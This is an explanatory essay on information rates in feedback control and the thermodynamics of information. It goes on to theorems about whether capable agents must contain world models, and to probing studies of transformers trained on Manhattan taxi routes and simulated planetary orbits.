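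The information rate needed to hold x at a single point depends on the stretching near that point, not the average over the whole chaotic path. Near 0.735, each step of the logistic map multiplies errors by 2 − r = −1.78, so holding x there takes more than log₂ 1.78 = 0.83 bits per step. Nair, Evans and colleagues studied the minimum rate for a wide class of nonlinear systems in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. For linear systems, similar methods handle all three and give the same minimum rate.

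### Predicting a system and steering it

An agent can therefore steer a system without being able to predict its natural course. A person can balance a broom without knowing which way it would otherwise have fallen ten seconds from now. Successful control also makes the future easier to predict, since we can predict that a well-balanced broom will still be upright in ten seconds.

Sahai and Mitter point out that the sensor in a control loop needs a faster link than an outside observer who only wants to describe the same movements. This looks paradoxical, but the observer can treat the system as an ordinary, well-behaved process because the controller has already stabilised it. The sensor's link must be good enough to describe the unstable system that would exist without control. If the sensor used the observer's slower link, the controller could no longer keep the system stable.

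Even a controller that predicts well needs an action strong enough to counter the errors it detects, and it needs to act in time. If errors quadruple at each step (a = 4) and the correction arrives three steps late, the error has already grown 64-fold.

A controller that can't make corrections later faces the same problem as a forecaster. Someone who throws a dart can't correct it in flight, so they must account for its whole path when they throw it. Feedback helps only an agent that can observe and act again before the errors grow too large. Under the doubling rule, an agent that must choose its last correction 50 steps in advance needs to know at least 50 digits of x when it chooses, however well it observes x afterwards.

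The data-rate theorem applies only to controllers that leave the instability in place and correct its effects. A clamp can hold a broom upright without a sensor because it removes the instability. A low data rate therefore shows that control is weak only if we know the controller has no way to remove the instability.

### What a bit is worth in energy

The same accounting applies in thermodynamics, where the controller gains energy. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that watches individual gas molecules and sorts the fast ones from the slow. The sorting seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which nobody can keep extracting work from surroundings at a single temperature.

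In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon to its simplest form, an engine with a single gas particle in a box. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Fluctuation Theorem with Information Exchange*, use it to explain how information becomes work. The demon slides a barrier into the middle of the box and checks which side the particle is on, which gives it one bit of information. It then lets the particle push the barrier slowly towards the empty side, like a piston, while heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature constant. By the time the particle has the whole box again, it has done work equal to:

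kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The box is then back in its original condition, so the demon can start again.

A blind demon gains nothing on average, because it doesn't know which way to let the barrier move. A demon whose sensor is right nine times in ten has 0.53 bits of information, like the agent with that sensor in the exclusive-or game, so it can extract at most 0.53 kT ln 2 of work. To extract that much, it should stop the barrier when the side it believes holds the particle fills nine tenths of the box. If it always let the barrier go all the way, it would lose a great deal of energy whenever the sensor was wrong, because the barrier would compress the particle into almost no space.

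Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control*, develop a general theory for systems of this kind, including ones that a controller measures repeatedly. For a single measurement at a constant temperature, the generalised second law is:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

W is the average work the controller extracts. ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the energy that can do useful work at that temperature, so −ΔF is the most work anyone could extract without information. I is the mutual information the measurement provides, in nats. One bit is ln 2 nats, so each bit can add at most kT ln 2 of work.

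This has the same form as the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, with one term for what is possible without information and one for what information adds. The 2012 paper also shows that any information the demon's record still carries about the system after the feedback must be subtracted from I, because the demon hasn't yet turned it into work.

### Why the demon doesn't break the second law

The demon's memory holds one bit after each cycle, and the demon has to erase that bit before it can reuse the memory. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, the entropy that the memory loses has to go into the surroundings. For the ideal Szilard engine, erasing the bit uses exactly as much work as the engine extracted.

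Measurement requires work in some devices and none in others, so erasure doesn't always account for all the energy Maxwell's demon uses. Sagawa and Ueda explain that the work of measuring and erasing together cancels the demon's gain. Their later paper derives limits on measurement, feedback and erasure from a single inequality.

Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which Takahashi and Hayashi describe as far beyond current hardware. They also warn that the limit applies only when the energy accounting includes the memory. A device given blank memory can copy any number of bits into it with almost no heat, because copying onto a blank register is reversible. The blank memory is then a kind of fuel that took energy to prepare.

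These amounts of energy are too small to explain why agents lack information in practice. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The energy a bit can supply is also unrelated to how much the bit helps an agent reach its goals. Fifty bits about the positions of gas particles can yield at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of work, while a fifty-bit password can open a channel for a million-bit message.

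### A particle that climbs stairs

*Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) describes a working version of the demon built by a Japanese team. The team pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in a water-based solution, so that the pair could only rotate. An electric field acted on the beads like a spiral staircase, with barriers of about 3 kT between the steps. Random knocks from water molecules sometimes pushed the beads up a step, but more often down.

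Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and computer measured the angle of the beads. If a random knock had carried them into a chosen region partway up a barrier, the computer inverted the field's pattern, turning peaks into valleys. The beads then tended to slide forward into the next valley up the stairs. If the measurement found the beads anywhere else, the computer did nothing.

With the shortest delay between measurement and response, 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed. They gained an average of 0.062 kT of free energy per cycle beyond the work the field did on them. The ordinary second law allows no such gain. The computer found the beads in the chosen region in 5.9% of cycles, so each yes-or-no reading carried 0.22 nats of information on average, or about a third of a bit. The generalised second law allows a gain of up to 0.22 kT from that much information, so the efficiency was 28%.

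The camera's information was useless if the computer acted on it too late. The beads took about 10 milliseconds to settle into a valley, and *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) explains that they drifted down the stairs if the computer took longer than that to respond. By then, the beads had usually left the place where the camera had seen them.

The experiment shows that a computer can use information about the beads to increase their free energy, and the size of the increase is consistent with the bound. Toyabe and colleagues also confirmed a stronger equation that covers the fluctuations from cycle to cycle as well as the average. But they didn't count the energy their computer used. If the computer drew 100 watts, it used about 10²² times as much energy per cycle as the beads gained. The experiment also didn't test whether agents need models or how much they must know to reach a goal,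 because the team had worked out in advance when to invert the field, and the computer only followed a fixed rule with two cases.

### A test of how tight the bound is

An efficiency of 28% does not show whether any real device can reach the limit. In *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018), Paneru, Lee and colleagues tested a tighter version of the bound, which excludes information that the engine's own procedure makes unavailable. They used a focused laser beam to hold a plastic bead, 2 micrometres across, in water at 300 kelvin. The laser acted like a spring, and random knocks typically moved the bead 28 nanometres from the centre.

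In each cycle, the team measured the bead's position to within about 1 nanometre. If the bead was more than 14 nanometres to the right of the trap's centre, they moved the centre 28 nanometres to the right. This took about 20 microseconds, so the bead had no time to move. The bead was now closer to the centre, and the energy released from the "spring" counted as extracted work. Over 100,000 cycles, the extracted work averaged 0.197 kT per cycle, against 0.200 kT of available information, which gives an efficiency of 98.5% with an uncertainty of 1.1 percentage points. This figure also excludes the energy used to detect the bead and move the trap.

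The two percentages aren't comparable, because the two teams divided by different amounts of information. The bead was more than 14 nanometres to the right in about 31% of cycles, so the decision whether to move the trap carried 0.62 nats of information. Measured the same way as the 2010 experiment, the later engine was about 32% efficient. Most of the rest was lost when the bead settled into its new position, because it released energy as heat that a slower, reversible procedure could have turned into work.

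## Must a successful agent contain a model of its world?

The computer that drove the beads up their staircase followed a fixed rule. It had information about where the beads were but no way to predict where they would go next, so it had no world model. According to several theorems, a successful agent must have one. The definition of success differs between theorems, and the more varied the tasks, the more the agent must know.

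### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems is also the weakest. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that sees the state X and takes an action A, where X and A together determine the outcome Y. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of Y is as low as the dynamics allow. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

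For the proof, suppose that a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the action with the rarer outcome to the action with the more common one would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. This would lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always take the same one without raising the entropy.

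Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions. They concluded that anyone designing a good regulator must build a model of the system, and that a brain must model its surroundings to keep the organism alive efficiently.

The tray game shows how little this kind of model may contain. Always pressing the left button removes all the entropy, and this rule counts as a model of the tray because it assigns an action to every state, even though the action is always the same. *General agents contain world models* objects that the supposed model could be a constant like this. Always pressing the right button also counts as a model, although it produces the worst outcome. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally good actions is just as successful but isn't a model even in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such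 regulators and called them unnecessarily complex.

The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers still debate whether it shows what its title claims. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that by "model", people usually mean something that reconstructs the system's variables. Conant and Ashby knew that the word has a wide range of meanings. Their examples run from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that shows only the connections accurately, and they found no natural boundary between models and other things.

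Wentworth proposed two repairs. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the milder one, in which the regulator sees only something related to the state. Its best action then depends on how likely each state is, given what it has seen. This is closer to having beliefs, but the best action could still be the same every time.

The stronger repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* uses an information bottleneck to force the regulator to have a model. Suppose an agent watches ten flips of a coin that could have any bias, stores what it needs in a small memory, and only later learns which bets it can make on future flips. The agent can forget the order of the flips, because only the number of heads affects the chances. But if the bets come at many different odds, it must remember which of the 11 possible numbers of heads it saw to always bet as well as possible. This takes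 about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 for the full record.

If an agent must take varied bets on a coin, the smallest sufficient memory contains exactly what the past flips imply about the coin, which is a model in the ordinary sense. If the agent only faces an even-money bet on the next flip, one bit is enough, because it only has to remember which side came up more often. An agent with a small memory therefore has to drop irrelevant detail, but it must still keep whatever its range of tasks requires.

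### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance. They considered these better than regulators that respond only to errors, which can't act until an error has occurred. A cow's skin, for example, senses a cold wind, and its body responds before its blood cools. If the cow relied only on the part of its brain that responds to falling blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before it produced more heat.

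The internal model principle, a result from control engineering, covers controllers whose only input is the error. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits it to Francis and Wonham (1976) and describes it as formalizing, for linear control, the idea that regulation requires a model.

A car's cruise control is an example. On a steady slope, the engine must keep supplying extra power even after the car has returned to its target speed. The controller's input, the difference between the actual and target speeds, is then zero, so the controller must have stored the right amount of extra power. This stored constant is a model of the slope, which is a constant disturbance. To cancel the rocking from a regular ten-second swell, a ship's controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

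The principle assumes that the system is linear and that the controller removes the error completely in the long run, even if the system's properties change slightly. A cruise control that is allowed to run 1 km/h too slow doesn't need the stored constant. The principle requires a model only of the disturbance or the moving target, not of the car or the ship.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

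In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment's dynamics when the agent has a single goal. The environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. Every action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state, and its policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Its goal is to collect as much state-dependent reward as possible over time.

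Suppose that an observer knows nothing about the environment and considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. If the observer then learns which policy is optimal, the information gained about the environment is exactly:

n log₂ m bits

This holds for any reward function that isn't constant, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a limited time, its long-run average reward, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards.

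The proof first shows that every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Suppose policy 1 is best in some environment. In each state where policy 2 takes a different action, the proof swaps the transition probabilities of the two actions. Policy 2 then behaves in the new environment exactly as policy 1 did in the old one, so policy 2 is now best. Since the swap only relabels actions, it preserves the volume of any set of environments. The set of environments where policy 1 is best therefore has the same volume as the set where policy 2 is best.

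The proof also has to rule out ties. The difference between two policies' rewards is a very smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. There is an environment in which one policy does better than the other, so the difference isn't zero everywhere, and ties have probability zero. The space of environments therefore divides into mⁿ equal parts, one for each policy. Learning which part contains the true environment provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

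With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so the optimal one provides 3 bits of information about the environment. The environment has six combinations of state and action, each with three transition probabilities. Because these add up to 1, two numbers specify all three, and a full description takes 12 real numbers. Giving each of them to one part in a thousand would take about 120 bits. The gap widens in larger environments. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the optimal policy provides about 3,300 bits, while describing the environment takes almost ten million numbers.

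A simplified case shows what information the 3 bits contain. Suppose the agent starts in a random state, acts once, and gets the most reward for reaching state 3. For each starting state, the optimal policy shows which action is more likely to lead to state 3. The observer initially estimates that each action leads there a third of the time. After learning the policy, the observer raises the estimate to 47% for the action the policy chooses and lowers it to 20% for the other. But the observer can't tell whether the true figures are 90% and 10% or 31% and 30%.

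### Is that a world model?

The entropy of the optimal policy is also n log₂ m bits, because all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be optimal. A policy of this kind therefore can't provide more than n log₂ m bits of information about anything. The optimal policy provides that much about the environment because the environment determines it completely.

A policy can reach the same limit without being good, so the number of bits doesn't measure skill. The worst possible policy also provides n log₂ m bits, since it is the best policy for the opposite reward. So does the policy that always takes the action most likely to leave the state unchanged. An optimal policy does contain as much information about the environment as it has room for, and Harwood and colleagues call this an implicit world model. But the model is very partial, and lets an observer predict the environment only slightly better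 than before seeing the policy.

One of the eight policies in the example is blind, taking action 1 in every state, but an observer who learns that it is optimal still gains 3 bits of information about the dynamics.

How much the observer gains depends on what they already knew. In the tray game, an observer who knows what the buttons do learns nothing from being told the best policy. The proof doesn't require a uniform starting distribution, only one that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. That condition often fails in practice, because people know in advance that a car's brake is more likely than its accelerator to stop it.

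The theorem covers only optimal agents that see the whole state, have no memory and never act at random. The paper leaves open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain.

### Recovering the dynamics from an agent with many goals

An agent's policy for one goal reveals only which action is better in each state. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at many goals, an observer can also recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from its policy.

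Each goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and they can offer alternatives. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a maximum failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n:

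chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

To recover a transition probability, the observer gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two predictions. Suppose that the observer wants to know how often a stuck door opens when a robot pushes it, and that the answer is 30%. The goal is to push the door ten times and end in one of two ways. If the robot's first move is L, the door must open at most r times. If its first move is R, the door must open more than r times. The observer asks for the robot's first move for each value of r:

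| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | R |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | R |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | R |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | L |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | L |

An optimal robot switches from R to L at r = 3, which is the median number of openings. From this alone, the observer can infer that each push opens the door with a probability between 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the complete dynamics.

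An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place. If its failure rate can be as high as 40%, it could choose L at r = 2, because a 38% chance is more than 60% of a 62% chance. But it couldn't choose R at r = 3, where the worse option is only 54% as likely to succeed as the better one. The uncertainty is therefore limited, and the paper proves that the estimate of a transition probability P is never wrong by more than:

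√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 99%, goals must be 80 times as deep to give the same accuracy as at 20%.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the maximum error at depth 100 is about 0.005, or five times P. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about an unlikely but important event.

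The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed laws, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it sees the whole state, and that it doesn't act at random. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth at which the agent still had a low average failure rate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the observer still recovered the dynamics with low average error. The experiment doesn't show whether the procedure would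 be practical in an environment with far more states.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The Google DeepMind paper also proves that an agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need a world model. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it chooses the left door over the right, the left door might open 90% of the time or 1%. An observer therefore can't use the agent's choices to put any limits on a particular transition probability.

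This does not contradict the n log₂ m theorem, which holds even for an agent that acts only once, because the two results measure different things. In the example with three states, learning the optimal policy improves the observer's average estimate, but a single probability could still have any value between 0 and 1.

### Knowledge of causes

Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024, about agents that adapt to changes in the environment rather than to new goals. According to *General agents contain world models*, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

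Adapting to changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a room has a thermometer that always shows the right temperature. An agent that can turn on a heater or open a window can plan perfectly if it knows how each action affects the temperature and the reading. It doesn't need to know whether the temperature determines the reading or the reverse. But if somebody breaks the thermometer, the agent needs to know that the temperature determines the reading to work out that the room will stay warm.

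Nayebi also points out that an observer who recovers the transition probabilities learns how likely each outcome is after an action, but not what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. If two drugs each cure half of all patients, the probabilities are the same whether the drugs cure the same half or opposite halves.

### Random choices and hidden states

Agents that act partly at random are harder to learn from. In the door problem, the chances of the two options always add up to 100%, so a robot that tosses a coin for its first move succeeds half the time whatever the true probability is. Its failure rate is never more than 50%, but its choices reveal nothing about that probability. Cifuentes proved that the dynamics can be recovered from an agent that acts partly at random if its failure rate is below 50%. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n,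 but the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes's extension to partially observed environments implies, oddly, that an agent must know the transition probabilities to be near-optimal even if all the states look the same to it. This is because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, the agent moves at random after its first move, and with no time limit it will eventually push the door often enough. Only the first move takes knowledge, which an agent that sees nothing would have to get from somewhere else, such as its designer.

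Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slower success counted for less. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the dynamics.

Nayebi replaced the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of success. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen, and the event happens 80% of the time. Betting on the event wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%, so a bet against it falls short of the best chance by three quarters. If the agent's regret is 3%, it therefore bets the wrong way only 4% of the time. An agent with low regret must usually get such clear cases right, even if its choices are partly random.

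If the agent does well on every goal, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. A limit only on average regret gives a weaker guarantee. The upper bound on the average error never falls below that regret, however deep the goals, because the agent could be completely wrong about a few transitions.

For partially observed environments, Nayebi considers agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. Even-money bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, since it should bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. An observer can estimate them by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating this with different lotteries. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, an optimal agent's choices reveal the probabilities to within about 0.05 on average.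 If the agent has an average regret of 1%, this guarantee weakens to 0.15.

Nayebi also proved that such an agent needs a memory. Suppose an agent faces a closed box that has either a 90% or a 10% chance of containing food, depending on what the agent saw earlier. If it remembers what it saw, it can bet correctly 90% of the time in both cases. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, or randomize with the same probabilities, so its success rate averages only 50% across the two. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes any two histories after which it should confidently make opposite bets.

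| Result | What the agent achieves | Main assumptions | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible entropy | Simplest regulator, sees the state | A fixed action for each state |
| Internal model principle | No lasting error, despite small changes | Linear system, controller sees only the error | A model of the disturbance |
| Harwood and colleagues | Highest reward for one goal | Sees the state, no memory or randomness | n log₂ m bits about the dynamics |
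| *General agents contain world models* | Limited failure rate on every goal up to some depth | Sees the state, no randomness | Approximate transition probabilities |
| Richens and Everitt | Adapts to many changes in the environment | Changes are sufficiently varied | A causal model |
| Cifuentes | Failure rate below 50% on every goal up to some depth | Goals refer to true states | Approximate transition probabilities |
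| Nayebi (partial observation) | Low average regret on bets | Bets include enough clear cases | A memory that separates histories with opposite bets |

### Are the goals predictions in disguise?

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the Google DeepMind proof feel unnatural, and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. For example, few people would ask a robot to make sure that a door opens at most three times in ten. The objection applies even more strongly to Nayebi's theorems about partial observation. In those theorems, the agent only announces a bet and the environment then carries out a prescribed series of actions, so it isn't surprising that the agent must know something about the odds to bet well.

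But ordinary decisions can also depend on probabilities. The maintenance robot should attempt the repair if this is more likely to work than finding an engineer. Cifuentes showed that much simpler choices are enough to recover the dynamics from a deterministic agent. In the door problem, the agent could choose whether to aim for the door opening on one push or staying shut for several pushes in a row. The door opens on one push with probability 0.3. It stays shut for three pushes in a row with probability 0.34, and for four with probability 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

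An agent can also be very useful without being good at such choices. These theorems don't imply that an agent knows about a given part of the environment if it has only one goal, or is good only at goals that don't depend on that part. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals.

### Does the agent use the model?

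An observer may be able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent never uses one to make decisions. A long enough table of high tides would let an astronomer work out how long the moon takes to go through its phases, but a sailor can use the table without knowing anything about the moon. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges this. It claims that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

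Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept a version of the view that the observer, rather than the agent, supplies the model. They note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, but argue that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model of its environment. If an observer can interpret every successful regulator this way, we can't use that interpretation to identify which ones have the information to predict anything.

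The procedure for recovering transition probabilities is less open to this suspicion. It works the same way in every environment that meets the assumptions, and its only input is the agent's choices. If the door opened 60% of the time, a competent robot would switch from R to L at a different point, and the observer would get a different answer. The information must therefore come from the agent. By contrast, older theorems in decision theory let an observer assign beliefs and preferences even to a policy that acts purely at random and needn't have learned anything.

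A look-up table could still pass the test. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 values of r for each, a table of the correct first moves would take only 25 kilobytes. The table would plainly encode the dynamics. In the door example, its entries would begin R, R, R, L, L, and the three Rs out of ten pushes would represent a probability of about 0.3. But the agent would use the entries only to look up its next move, never to predict what the door will do.

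A table of answers for every possible goal would be far too large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles them all must compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. If a proof requires agents to handle only fewer and simpler goals, it applies to more agents, but an agent can also more easily meet that requirement without using a model.

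Nayebi's memory theorem implies slightly more about the agent's internal structure. It shows that some internal states must differ, but not what form they take. If two agents' memories each contain only the distinctions that the same set of bets requires, one memory can be translated into the other, but neither has to resemble a map or a simulation.

An agent can also know more than its behaviour reveals. An agent with an accurate model may fail at many goals because it plans badly, and the theorems then don't guarantee that an observer can recover any of the model from its behaviour. Examining the agent's internals may reveal knowledge that its choices do not. An experimenter can also alter what looks like the model and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, which may show whether the agent uses that knowledge.

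## Do trained AI systems contain models of the worlds they act in?

World models are easiest to look for when the world is small and researchers know it completely. Researchers train a neural network on sequences from such a world, like routes through a city or the moves of a game, and then search the network for a representation of the map or the board. Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers to predict the next symbol. Researchers search the long lists of numbers, called activations, that each layer produces.

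### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on routes through Manhattan and concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same transformer and found an almost complete map.

Each training route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the next turn in shortest routes, in shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and in random walks. All of the networks almost always predicted a turn that exists. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

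But choosing legal moves can take very little knowledge. The same paper describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The team therefore used harder tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The network trained on random walks, the one both teams studied, passed this test only about half the time. When the team mapped the streets that the network's routes implied, some ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips didn't seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map.

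Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations at each intersection, then compared new activations with these averages. The comparison identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

Decoding the position this way is only weak evidence that the network uses a map. The origin and the list of turns already determine where the taxi is, so a decoder might pick up information that the network carries along from its input but never uses.

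Editing the activations gives stronger evidence. The researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's true position and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It chose that turn in only 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit.

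The network also has a set of activations that encode the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed them, the network still chose legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

Most of the illegal turns happen because the network stops tracking the taxi's position correctly. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations, so they overlap. If the pattern for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. The pattern for the true position was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations were about fifty times as common in the test as in training. Many tracking errors don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with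 the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

To check this explanation, the team strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share that reached their destination despite detours rose from 63% to 72%. The edit fixed only some of the failures, so either it was crude or the network has other faults. Still, the original test results had been wrongly read as showing that the network had no map, when it has one but loses track of its position.

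### How the training routes affect the map

Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on networks trained on other kinds of routes. In their detour test, they replaced three in four turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, while the taxi could still reach its destination in time.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection decoded correctly | Error when steering by the compass | Detour test passed |
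|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

This broadly fits the theorems, in which more varied tasks require more knowledge. A taxi can follow a shortest route using only a sense of direction and the right turns at familiar places, but a random walk can lead anywhere. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because a random-walk network about as small as the shortest-path one still had 99.7% of its intersections decoded reliably. The amount of data might explain some of it, since the random-walk networks trained on 91 million routes and the shortest-path network on 2.9 million.

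The decoding method matters too. Vafa and colleagues trained a different decoder on the shortest-path network, and it found the taxi's current position 91% of the time. Such an average may be high because busy intersections dominate it.

The shortest-path network is a harder case for the theorems than it first appears. Its goals aren't narrow, since it can take any of thousands of intersections as its destination. If it never failed, an observer could recover most of the map from its answers by drawing a street wherever its route between two intersections was a single turn long. This leaves the question of why it copes so badly with detours.

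One answer is that the theorem on agents with many goals assumes that the agent observes the whole state. The taxi network's input doesn't include its current location, so it has to infer it from the origin and the turns so far. Shortest routes cover only a small fraction of the possible histories, and one forced detour takes the network outside that fraction.

The detour results from 2024 support this explanation. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes of that length would include at least one detour at that rate. Nearly every route with a detour therefore seems to have failed. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half the turns were detours.

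A network with a better map doesn't always steer better. The smaller random-walk network passed 77.5% of the detour tests and the larger one passed 63.1%, although edits to the larger network's map worked more reliably. This is consistent with the theorems, because an agent can have an accurate model and still use it badly.

### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict its world very well without learning the laws that physicists would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

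To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the team trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a limited set of correct answers. A network that already worked with masses and distances should have learned this easily, but this network's predictions were poor. The team then searched for formulas that fitted the predictions, and found a different one for each sample of solar systems. None was Newton's, and some didn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

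In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore gravity, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

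What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a network's activations encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but encoded the force less accurately. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If the time step Δt is short, then:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

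The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the effect of gravity.

The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions. Its model resembled that of Johannes Kepler, who described elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them. An ellipse is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, so the training task didn't require a force law. Forces would matter if something changed, for instance if a second star passed close by. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to changes in its environment.

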